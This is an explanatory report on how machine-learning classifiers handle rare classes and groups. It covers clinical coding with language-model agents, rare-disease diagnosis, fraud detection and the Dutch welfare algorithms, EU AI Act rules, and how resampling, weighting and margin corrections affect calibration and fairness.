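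*Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies, eight of which avoided the problem by reporting results only for the 50 most common codes. In MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital records, those 50 codes make up 34% of the codes assigned, and every hospital stay has at least one code outside them. Even the 800 most common codes include every code assigned in only about 20% of stays.

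The gap between the two averages is large in practice. Motzfeldt and colleagues tested PLM-ICD, a leading trained classifier, on about 1,000 codes and found a micro-F1 of 0.48 and a macro-F1 of 0.25. They also cite an earlier finding that a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its number of training examples up to about 100, then levels off. A code with five examples therefore tends to score much lower than one with 100, while a code with 5,000 scores little better than one with 500.

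### Finding rare codes with language models

A language model can look codes up instead of learning each one from labelled examples. Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system that follows the steps of a human coder. It picks out passages that may justify a code, searches the classification's alphabetical index, checks the candidates against the coding rules and then chooses the final codes. The index includes rare diseases as well as common ones, so the system has no learned preference for frequent codes. With a large open model, its macro-F1 of 0.28 was slightly higher than PLM-ICD's, but its micro-F1 of 0.43 was lower. When a mid-sized version could choose from all 70,000 codes instead of 1,000, its macro-F1 fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

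*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results by code frequency. It uses 150 discharge summaries, chosen so that rare, uncommon and common codes were all well represented. It compares PLM-ICD with CodeSeeker (a version of the lookup system) and with an agent that decides for itself when to search the index, consult the guidelines or submit a code. The table shows CodeSeeker and the agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models had surpassed by late 2026. F1 is calculated over all the codes in a frequency band together.

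| System and measure | Rare codes (up to 100 training examples) | Uncommon codes (101–1,000) | Common codes (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, F1 | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| CodeSeeker, F1 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Agent, F1 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Agent, recall | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.505 |
| Agent, precision | 0.317 | 0.467 | 0.674 |
| Same model without tools, recall | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.460 |
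| Same model without tools, precision | 0.127 | 0.245 | 0.543 |

The agent's recall is only about 11 percentage points lower on rare codes than on common ones, but its precision is less than half as high. Its main problem with rare codes is assigning them to patients who don't have the condition. Some of the drop in precision is unavoidable, because precision falls as a condition gets rarer, even if the system is equally good at detecting it and ruling it out. The reference tools helped mostly by preventing these false assignments, raising precision on rare codes from 13% to 32%, but recall only from 32% to 40%.

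PLM-ICD's low score on rare codes may be partly due to its cut-off. Yock and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.45 for every code, chosen to maximise micro-F1, which depends mostly on common codes. Lower cut-offs for rare codes might have caught some of the codes it missed. Gan and colleagues criticise using one cut-off for all codes because it ignores how common each code is and how much harm an error does.

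CodeSeeker's strong result on rare codes also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-5.2 in place of Claude Opus 4.6, its F1 on rare codes fell from 0.560 to 0.341. Systems can miss codes for reasons other than rarity. On a separate set of codes for injuries and their causes, CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 whether the codes were rare or common. An injury often needs one code for the wound, another for how it happened and a third for where, and CodeSeeker's fixed sequence of steps rarely found the accompanying codes.

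Trained classifiers can improve too. In *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (2025), adding medical knowledge about each code raised F1 by 0.103 on codes with at most 10 training examples. Artificial examples have helped less. In *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes* (2025), Vo, Wu and Ding generated 90,000 discharge summaries covering 7,902 codes and described the gain in macro-F1 as modest.

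### From rare codes to rare diseases

A rare billing code doesn't always stand for a rare disease. It may describe an unusual complication of a common disease, or a very specific kind of accident. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) therefore tests diagnosis without relying on billing codes. Its cases come from real clinical notes that mention rare diseases. The mentions were matched to Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. Language models did far worse at suggesting the right rare disease than earlier research had reported. Some of the earlier tests used carefully written case studies, whose patients can differ greatly from those in everyday notes. High recall on published cases is therefore weak evidence that a model will find the same diseases on a hospital ward. The models tested date from January 2026 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better.

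The more than 7,000 known rare diseases together affect a few per cent of the population. *Decoding Rarity* (2025), a review of language models for rare diseases, attributes missed and late diagnoses to the low prevalence of each disease and to symptoms that vary or resemble those of more common illnesses. Low prevalence can make a disease unlikely even when the symptoms point strongly to it. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and a pattern of symptoms is 1,000 times as common among people who have the disease as among people who don't. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that pattern has only a 9% chance of having the disease.

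A program that names only the most probable diagnosis will therefore name something else. It will be correct for ten of every eleven such patients and will always miss the one with the rare disease. If it instead lists every diagnosis with a probability above 5%, the rare disease will be on the list, and doctors will test eleven patients to find one who has it. That is worthwhile if the test is a blood sample and the disease is treatable, but not if the test is dangerous surgery. In either case, the people who might benefit from the test also bear its risks.

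### Unequal misses among patients

Misses can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others. Afrose, Song and colleagues studied a neural network that uses hospital measurements to predict which patients will die during their stay (*Subpopulation-specific Machine Learning Prognosis for Underrepresented Patients with Double Prioritized Bias Correction*). Deaths made up 13.5% of the training data, so they were far less rare than most of the diseases above. The network's accuracy was 85% and its ROC area was 0.86. It correctly classified about 88% of the patients who survived but only 61% of those who died.

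The network missed half of the Black patients who died (50% recall) and 17% of the Hispanic patients who died (83% recall). Black patients made up 9.6% of the training data, so the network may have missed so many because it had too few of them to learn from. But some other small groups did well. In a second task, predicting which breast cancer patients would die within five years, men made up only 0.6% of the data, and results for men and women were similar. Recall in that task was 74% for Black patients and 61% for Hispanic patients, the reverse of the order in the hospital data.

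Age made a larger difference in the breast cancer task. Recall was 58% for patients in their forties and 91% for those aged 90 or over. Death within five years is much more common among the oldest patients, so recall was probably lower for the younger group because the class is rarer there, as with the surgeons and nurses in the last section. The hospital network had low precision for patients under 30. Only 9% of those it predicted would die did so, compared with 40% across all ages.

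The differences between racial groups in the hospital data are uncertain because they are based on few deaths. If Black patients died at about the average rate, the 14,681 training cases included roughly 190 deaths of Black patients. A test set one-fifth that size would contain about 40. If the network identified 20 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be 35% to 65%, which includes the overall recall of 61%. The study is good evidence that an accuracy of 85% can conceal a recall of 50% in one group, but weaker evidence that the network is systematically worse for Black patients.

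### How many suspects are innocent

Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 payments or benefit claims are fraudulent, and each comes from a different person. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds 160 of the 200 frauds and misses 40. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 honest people, so 86% of the 1,158 people it flags are innocent.

The share of innocent people among those flagged depends heavily on how common fraud is. The next table keeps the same recall and false positive rate and adds the fraud rates of three public datasets that *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) lists.

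| Fraud rate | Frauds found per 100,000 | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.172% | 138 | 998 | 88% |
| 0.2% | 160 | 998 | 86% |
| 1.10% | 880 | 989 | 53% |
| 5.96% | 4,768 | 940 | 16% |

The number of innocent people flagged barely changes, because nearly everyone is honest in all four cases. When 0.2% of people are fraudulent, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 0.16% at the same recall for about half of its flags to be correct.

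An honest person has a 1% chance of being flagged in any one check, but people are checked more than once. If the errors were independent, ten yearly checks would wrongly flag nearly 10% of honest people at least once. If the errors instead depend on a lasting circumstance, such as an irregular income or a large household, the classifier will flag fewer honest people but flag them repeatedly.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after someone is flagged. An 86% error rate may be acceptable when a bank texts customers to ask about a payment, because a false alarm takes a few seconds to clear up. If a benefits office stops payments while it investigates, the same error rate means that hundreds of innocent people may be unable to pay their rent.

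The organisation that sets the cut-off may have little reason to count that harm. Suppose an undetected fraud costs a benefits office €2,000 and an investigation costs it €100. The office saves money by investigating anyone whose probability of fraud is above 5%. If each investigation of an innocent person also does €500 of harm to that person, counting this harm raises the best cut-off to 24%. The office's accounts would still show 5% as the better cut-off, because the person investigated bears the €500 of harm.

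### Rare fraud in a small group

Yalcin and colleagues examine what they call doubly imbalanced data, in which both fraud and one group of people are rare. Their main dataset contains a million artificial records, generated from real bank data to protect customers' privacy. About 1.1% of the records are fraudulent, and 4.3% belong to customers aged 50 or over. The training data hold 900,000 of the records:

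| | Fraud | Not fraud | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 1,332 | 37,062 | 3.5% |
| Under 50 | 8,594 | 853,012 | 1.0% |

Fraud by older customers is rare only in relative terms. It makes up 0.15% of the records, but those 1,332 examples are plenty for many classifiers.

Without any correction, three of the four standard classifiers were 99% accurate but had a recall on fraud that rounded to zero. The cut-off may be part of the reason, since the researchers adjusted it only in later experiments. The fourth classifier, naive Bayes, found 34% of the frauds, but only 5% of its flags were correct. It flagged older customers almost 16 times as often as younger ones. A second table, for training data with the same proportions, gives a ratio of only 3, so the size of the disparity is unclear.

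Yalcin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as ideal, meaning that the classifier flags the same share of both groups. Even a perfect classifier would violate this standard, called demographic parity, because fraud is 3.5 times as common among the older customers. A ratio of 16 still suggests that the classifier put too much weight on age or something related to it. But the false positive rate in each group, which the study doesn't report, would measure more directly how often honest older customers are wrongly flagged.

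The researchers then searched for the mix of training examples that gave the best combination of a ratio near 1 and a high Matthews correlation. To save time, they searched on a sample of 5,000 records. At the original rates, this sample would include about 55 frauds, seven of them by older customers, which is too few to settle how a classifier should treat that group. On the sample, the best random forest had a ratio of 1.00. On a much larger test set with the original proportions, it found 22% of the frauds, and 17% of its flags were correct. The ratio fell to 0.58, meaning it flagged older customers less often than younger ones, even though older customers had a higher fraud rate.

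The study's precision figure for logistic regression trained on balanced data probably comes from a balanced test set. A table lists 77% precision, with accuracy and recall both at 76%. According to the text, the test data had the original class proportions, but precision would then be about 3%.

### Labels that depend on an investigation

A classifier learns to detect fraud from cases labelled as fraud, but an authority can confirm fraud only in the cases it investigates. The people it doesn't investigate are either honest or undetected, and the records don't show which.

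Suppose a city pays benefits to two groups of 10,000 people, and 2% of each group commit fraud. Officials check 1,000 people from the first group and 200 from the second, choosing at random within each group. They confirm 20 frauds in the first and 4 in the second. If the city trains a classifier on all 20,000 people and labels everyone it didn't check as honest, fraud will look five times as common in the first group. The classifier will give members of that group higher scores, so officials will check more of them and confirm more fraud there. Fraud will then seem more common in the first group in the next round of training data too.

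Training only on the people officials investigated removes this error in the example, because the checks were random and the confirmed rate is 2% in both groups. But real investigations usually begin with a tip or a suspicion. If officials investigate the first group on slight suspicion and the second only on strong suspicion, a larger share of the second group's investigations will confirm fraud, and that group will look riskier. The bias can go in either direction, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

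Recall is also impossible to measure from these records. The city can calculate the precision of its flags, the share of investigations that confirmed fraud, but it doesn't know how many frauds it never investigated. Investigating a random sample would give an estimate, but with a fraud rate of 0.2%, 10,000 random investigations would find about 20 frauds and put about 9,980 innocent people through a check.

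Medical labels have a milder form of the same problem. If nobody recognises a patient's rare disease, the records list the patient as healthy or as having something more common, and a classifier trained on those records learns to repeat the mistake. If doctors test one group less often, more of its cases will be mislabelled. Afrose and colleagues note that neither their own method, which adds examples from a neglected group, nor the other sampling methods can correct for under-diagnosis.

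### Three Dutch systems

The best-known welfare case is from the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays a benefit that covers part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning program to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the program learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials received no explanation of the scores.

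The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. By then, the wider scandal had brought down the government. The tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded the whole benefit back over a small error, which left many families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. Besides the program, strict repayment rules and separate fraud investigations of childcare agencies also did great harm, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented that harm.

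Rotterdam used a different program from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists at *Wired* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the program and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. The program calculated a risk score from 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, family situation and command of Dutch. It was trained on data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, so its scores reflected how officials had chosen those people. The journalists found that being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch tended to raise the score. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that inputs such as language could lead to biased results, and the city stopped using the program that year.

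Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with a program called Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the attempt in 2025. The developers left out sex and nationality and trained the program on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers changed the weights of the training examples. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the adjusted program wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

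In all three systems, an official reviewed flagged cases, and no program decided alone that someone had committed fraud. This review protects people only if the official can judge the case independently. An official who sees a high score without a reason for it may look harder for an error, and complicated benefit applications often contain one.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats fraud detection differently depending on who does it. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even if an official then decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because a flag can itself lead to scrutiny, delay or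 suspension of payments. By that reasoning, the three Dutch systems would probably all be high-risk. The Commission published its guidelines on the classification as a draft in May 2026.

Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The Commission also excludes systems that health insurers use to check whether a claim is valid. An innocent person flagged by a bank or insurer therefore has less protection under the Act than one flagged by a benefits office. *Recital 58* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) offers the justification that people who apply for public benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities. But a person whose only bank account is frozen may be just as vulnerable.

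Missed illness gets less attention in this part of the Act. According to the Commission, a system that decides who is eligible for a preventive screening, such as a mammogram, is high-risk. The same entry does not cover a system that only identifies people who may need preventive care, unless someone uses its results to prioritise or exclude patients. Medical software may still come under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

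Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and correct them. To compare errors between groups, they need to know who belongs to which group, but data on ethnicity or health have special legal protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows providers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

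The same amendment postponed the main obligations, and the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A city that introduced a program like Rotterdam's today could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although data protection and discrimination law would apply from the first day.

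## What corrections do to rare classes and to groups

When Amsterdam's developers reweighted the training data for Smart Check to correct one bias, other biases appeared. Corrections for rare classes can have similar side effects. They can raise recall while making the predicted probabilities wrong, and can help a rare class while widening the gap between groups.

### What each correction changes

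A classifier may miss a rare class because the cut-off is too high for its members, because it has too few examples to learn from, or because the majority dominates training. Each correction addresses a different one of these causes.

| Correction | What the support service would do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more cases | Search older archives for urgent messages | What the classifier can learn about the class |
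| Moving the cut-off | Flag every message above a probability of, say, 10% | The decisions only |
| Undersampling | Keep 100 of the 9,900 routine messages | The class proportions, at the cost of 9,800 examples |
| Oversampling | Copy each urgent message until there are 9,900 | The class proportions and the rare class's pull in training |
| SMOTE | Create 9,800 artificial urgent messages | The same, and also what the class looks like |
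| Class weights | Count the loss on each urgent message 99 times | The rare class's pull in training |
| Margin loss | Demand a larger lead in score for urgent messages | How far the boundary stays from the rare examples |

Of the seven corrections, only collecting more cases adds real examples. If the service has three reports of fires, the other six must rely on those three. But if the service adds 900 urgent messages from older archives and no routine ones, urgent messages will make up 9% of the training data instead of 1%, and the classifier will overstate the odds of urgency tenfold.

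Copying an urgent message 99 times and giving it a weight of 99 produce the same average loss, but the two methods can train a neural network differently because it learns from small random batches. Copying makes about half of every batch urgent, while weighting leaves many batches with no urgent message, and in the rest one or two urgent messages have a very large effect on the update.

### Blending rare examples

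SMOTE takes a rare example x, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and creates a new example somewhere on the line between them:

new example = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

SMOTE works if everything between two members of the class also belongs to it. In the support service, each of the three fire reports has only two other fire reports as possible neighbours, so at least three of its five neighbours are about outages or stolen accounts. Most of the artificial examples that SMOTE makes from a fire report will therefore mix it with a report of an outage or a stolen account.

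Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on many pairs of dataset and learning method. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of pairs on a score that combines the recall of the two classes at the default cut-off, but in only 49.7% on the ROC area and 34.3% on the precision-recall area, neither of which depends on a cut-off. So in this comparison SMOTE mostly moved the cut-off. With TabPFN-3.5, a strong recent network for tables of data, SMOTE lowered the ROC area by a median of 0.017.

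Many published gains are also overstated. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a sample that 37% of papers applying SMOTE to practical problems resampled the whole dataset before splitting off the test set. Artificial training examples can then be blends of test cases, so the classifier has in effect been trained on part of the test set. All eight studies they found that measured the effect of this mistake reported that it inflated results.

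Sharing the artificial data can expose the people behind the rare cases, such as patients with a rare disease in a medical dataset. Because every artificial record lies on a line between two real ones, an attacker can find real records by looking for points where several such lines meet. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that recovered 85% of the real minority records on average, and all of them at imbalance ratios of 20 or more.

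### A risk of 5% that reads as 84%

Balancing the training data raises the prior odds of urgency from 1/99 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the evidence in the message, so the classifier's odds for every message are 99 times too high. A message with a true probability of 5% has odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 5.2, or a probability of 84%.

| True probability | Probability after balancing |
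|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

Dividing the odds by 99 undoes the distortion. If q is the probability from the balanced classifier, the corrected probability is

p = q/(q + 99 × (1 − q))

For other proportions, replace 99 with the prior odds in the training data divided by the prior odds in use.

If 1% of messages are urgent, a 50% cut-off after balancing is equivalent to a 1% cut-off before it. A team that balances its data and keeps the default 50% cut-off is therefore treating one caught urgent message as worth up to 99 false alarms, probably without noticing.

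Balancing leaves the messages in the same order, at least when the classifier has plenty of data, so it does little harm if the service only uses the ranking. It does harm when somebody reads the classifier's score as a risk. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide-risk model whose developers gave a weight of 124/125 to people who had died by suicide and 1/125 to everyone else. Weights like these multiply the predicted odds by 124, so a person whose real risk is 1 in 125 would appear to have a risk of 50%.

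The formula assumes that balancing changed only the class proportions. SMOTE breaks that assumption, as described earlier, and some learning methods don't respond to new proportions in the way the formula requires. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification (2024)* found that random forests trained on undersampled data could still be badly calibrated after the correction. Their average prediction varied with the number of features tried at each split, a setting unrelated to how common the class is.

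### The damage in clinical models

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the calibration intercept to measure how much resampling inflates the risks predicted by logistic regression. The intercept is the amount one must add to every predicted log-odds to match the observed outcomes on average, so it is negative when the predicted risks are too high. The arithmetic above predicts an intercept of −4.6 when 1% of patients have the disease and −2.2 when 10% do. In the simulations, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower at 1% and −2.1 or lower at 10%, so the change in prior odds accounts for nearly all of the inflation.

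Their ovarian tumour data gave the same result. With 19% of the training cases malignant, the predicted intercept was −1.4, and the measured intercepts ranged from −1.3 to −1.5. A hospital that used these models to refer women for specialist surgery at an estimated risk of 30% or more would have had a lower net benefit than if it had referred nobody.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six learning methods and 18 simulated settings, with 2,000 datasets in each. On average, no model trained on corrected data was better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. The effects on ranking were mixed. When 2% of patients had the event, every correction improved the ranking of support vector machines and random forests but worsened that of XGBoost. The researchers then predicted deaths among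 34,098 intensive-care patients, and all the corrected models overestimated the risk.

Carriero and colleagues also report that recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities after training, could not always correct the miscalibration. Their method shifted all the log-odds by the same amount, but oversampling had also pushed the probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, which a uniform shift cannot fix. More flexible methods do better. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, fitting a curve on held-out cases cut the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. The uncorrected models had a gap of 0.052, but they were not recalibrated, so the comparison doesn't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration beats recalibration alone.

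Results from real patients are similar to those from simulated ones. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The median ROC area fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. In one dataset, where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left XGBoost's ROC area at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a score of 0.038.

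The one exception was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its precision-recall area. Even the uncorrected forest was badly calibrated on that task, so leaving the data alone does not guarantee good probabilities.

It is less clear how much of undersampling's harm comes from discarding data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* attributes the worst case in its tests to lost data. In that case, only about 50 training examples remained and the calibration gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Its evidence is that a second model, trained on a random sample of the same size, had a gap of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so both models had little data and an inflated prior for the rare class. Training on 50 examples in the original proportions would have separated the two effects. The inflated prior alone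 could produce a gap of that size, since it makes a class with a prevalence of 1.4% look about as common as the other class.

### Why weights can fade

Class weights have a different weakness in large networks, which can fit every training example. Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over the other class's score. Once an example is well fitted, its loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. With a weight of 99, the loss becomes

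99 × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − 4.6)

because the logarithm of 99 is 4.6. The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's lead by 4.6. While leads are around 2, this matters a great deal. But a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all the leads, and when they reach 100, a difference of 4.6 hardly moves the boundary. In the limit, a linear classifier trained on separable data reaches the same widest-margin boundary with or without weights.

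Weights still help early in training, when they offset the majority's greater influence, and stopping early keeps some of that benefit. Another approach is to learn the features from data in their natural proportions, then retrain only the final layer on balanced samples. Its proposers found that this worked better than balancing from the start, according to the survey by Intharah and colleagues.

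Something similar happens in random forests. The forests in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* kept splitting until each leaf held a single class, and a leaf that contains only urgent messages predicts "urgent" however those messages are weighted. This may partly explain why weights barely affected calibration in that study. It could also explain a result that puzzled Carriero and colleagues, whose random forests often stayed well calibrated after oversampling in the simulations, though not on the intensive-care data.

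### Larger margins for smaller classes

Margin losses try to keep the boundary away from the rare examples. The best known is LDAM, short for label-distribution-aware margin loss, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a text of class y, where the classifier gives each class j a score zⱼ, the loss is

−log[e^(z_y − Δ_y)/(e^(z_y − Δ_y) + sum of e^(zⱼ) over the other classes)]

with Δ_y = K/n_y^(1/4)

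Here n_y is the number of training examples in class y, and K is a constant that the engineer chooses. With 100 urgent messages and 9,900 routine ones, the urgent margin is 99^(1/4), or about 3.2, times the routine one. Suppose the urgent margin is 1, and an urgent message scores 2 for "urgent" and 1 for "routine". The ordinary loss is 0.31. LDAM subtracts the margin from the urgent score before computing the loss. This makes the two scores equal and raises the loss to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the message further from the boundary.

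The exponent of −1/4 comes from a bound on each class's error on new cases. The bound shrinks as the class's margin times the square root of n grows, where n is the number of training examples in that class. If the margins of two classes must add up to a fixed total, the sum of their bounds is smallest when each margin is proportional to n^(−1/4).

Lyu and colleagues proved that in a linear classifier that separates its training data, unequal margins change only the constant in the score, so using them is another way of moving the cut-off. A deep network can also change its features in response. Because a margin is a fixed amount of score, its effect fades as the scores grow, just as a weight's does, unless something stops that growth.

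### Better for the class, worse between groups

None of these methods takes account of who belongs to which group. Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, showed early on what this can do in text. Their task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, with labels taken from its emoji, and the data also marked each author as Black or white. In one version of the data, 90% of the tweets were happy. Black authors wrote 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones:

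| | Black authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 72% of all tweets | 18% |
| Sad | 2% | 8% |

The researchers measured performance with macro-F1. To measure fairness, they calculated the difference in recall between the groups for each class, averaged the two differences and subtracted the average from 1, so a perfectly fair classifier scores 1.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | Fairness score |
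|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LDAM with class weights | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| LDAM with a fairness term | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LDAM with weights for each class and group | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The class correction raised macro-F1 by 0.05 and lowered fairness by 0.08. When 70% or 80% of the tweets were happy, it lowered fairness by only 0.02 or 0.03.

The proportions suggest why. Sad tweets make up 3% of Black authors' tweets and 31% of white authors', so the prior odds differ by a factor of 16. A class weight multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, which leaves that factor of 16 in place for any classifier that can guess the author's group from the words. Here is what happens if the scores follow the two curves from earlier sections, the classifier knows the group, and weights multiply all the odds of "sad" by 9:

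| | Recall on sad tweets, Black / white authors | Happy tweets labelled sad, Black / white authors | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21% / 72% | 0.3% / 8% | 0.71 |
| Odds multiplied by 9 | 62% / 95% | 4.5% / 38% | 0.67 |

In this example, the correction narrows the recall gap on the rare class from 51 points to 33. The fairness score falls because the gap in false alarms grows from 8 points to 33. Subramanian and colleagues report only the average of the two gaps, so readers can't tell which one grew. That matters because if a flag brings help, the correction makes the classifier fairer to Black authors, but if a flag brings suspicion, the wider gap in false alarms gives white authors a new reason to call the classifier unfair.

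The fairness term in the third method is a penalty on differences between the groups' average outputs:

ρ × sum over groups of (group's average output − overall average output)²

The constant ρ sets how much fairness counts relative to performance. The term encourages equal average outputs, which is closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, as Subramanian and colleagues describe it. Even a perfect classifier would incur the penalty here, because the groups differ in how often they write sad tweets. The penalty probably helped because the ordinary classifier relied too much on clues to the author's race. Weighting each combination of class and group did nearly as well on fairness and better on macro-F1, though its fairness score fell to 0.75 when 70% of the tweets were happy.

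These results come from older language models on one artificial arrangement of the data, and corrections don't always have this effect. Intharah and colleagues found five studies, all in health care, that measured gaps between groups both with and without oversampling. Four found no harm, and the fifth had mixed results.

### Filling every cell

Correcting for class alone ignores groups, and one alternative is to balance every combination of class and group. Ma and colleagues analyse this approach in the November 2026 paper whose two theorems trace recall gaps to unequal prevalence and unequal group size. Two groups and two labels make four cells, and full balancing adds artificial examples to the smaller ones until they match the largest.

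They prove that full balancing reduces the recall gap by at least

[κ × c/(s_A × s_B)] × (prevalence term + group-size term + class term) − k × √ε

The factor in square brackets comes from their earlier theorems and is large when group B's class members are over-represented just below the cut-off. The three terms represent the three kinds of imbalance that full balancing removes. The last is the logarithm of the ratio of non-members to members in group A. The subtracted part accounts for imperfections in the artificial data. It depends on a constant k and on ε, the error of the generator, which matters most in the cells that need the most artificial data. Because of the square root, even a small error can have a large effect. For example, an ε of 1% gives a √ε of 10%.

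Full balancing therefore helps when the generator is good and B's members are concentrated just below the old cut-off. It equalises the number of examples in each cell but doesn't make the members of the class look alike in both groups. In the earlier example, members average +1 in group A and +0.5 in B, non-members average −1 in both, and the class makes up 1% of each group. With a shared cut-off of 2.30, recall is 10% in A and 4% in B. Full balancing moves the best cut-off to about −0.1, which raises recall to 87% in A and 73% in B but widens the gap from 6 points to 14. The theorem doesn't apply here because too few of B's members are near the old cut-off.

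Ma and colleagues therefore propose searching for the best amount of artificial data to add to each cell. The program starts with none and tries changing one cell at a time. It tests each change on real examples held out from training and accepts the one that most reduces the recall gap without raising the error rate by more than a set limit. It stops when no change helps enough.

In their main simulation, the average results over 200 runs were:

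| Training data | Recall gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.5% |
| Searched amounts with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

The accuracy figures come from a test set with equal numbers in all four cells, which favours balanced training. On real data, the researchers predicted reoffending and compared men with women. Full balancing again reduced the gap, and the search reduced it further, mostly in its first step.

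Neither test involved a rare class. In the simulation, the class made up 40% of group A and 25% of group B. The other test predicted reoffending, which is common. In other simulations, the results became unstable once a cell had very few examples. The support service has one urgent message in Welsh and 9,801 routine messages in other languages. Full balancing would require 9,800 artificial messages made from that one. SMOTE couldn't make any, because it needs a second urgent message in Welsh to blend with the first. The search would have almost no data for measuring recall in Welsh.

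### A separate cut-off for each group

The most direct way to equalise recall is to keep the same classifier and give each group its own cut-off. In the example with averages of +1 and +0.5, a shared cut-off of 0.75 finds 60% of the class members in A and 40% of those in B. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.25 raises B's recall to 60%, but it also raises B's false positive rate from 4% to 11%, while A's stays at 4%.

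Ma and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, because a classifier that already has a smaller gap needs less adjustment. In their simulations, when both methods were followed by separate cut-offs, the searched amounts generally gave better accuracy than full balancing, at a similar recall gap. On the reoffending data, full balancing sometimes did worse than leaving the training data unchanged.

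Critics can object that separate cut-offs treat people differently because of their group. Someone with a score of 0.5 is flagged in B but not in A. If a flag leads to a medical test, the person in A can complain that someone with the same score was tested instead. If it leads to a fraud investigation, an innocent person in B is more than twice as likely to face one as an innocent person in A. Some laws forbid separate cut-offs. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using them on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

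A single cut-off doesn't always treat people alike either, because its effect depends on what the score measures. In the earlier example, where prevalence is 10% in A and 1% in B, one cut-off on the evidence gives both groups equal recall. If the classifier reports probabilities instead, the same decisions require two cut-offs, 50% in A and 8% in B. The same rule can therefore look equal or unequal depending on which score the classifier reports. A classifier that infers a person's group from their words can also apply a different standard to each group, even if nobody set one.

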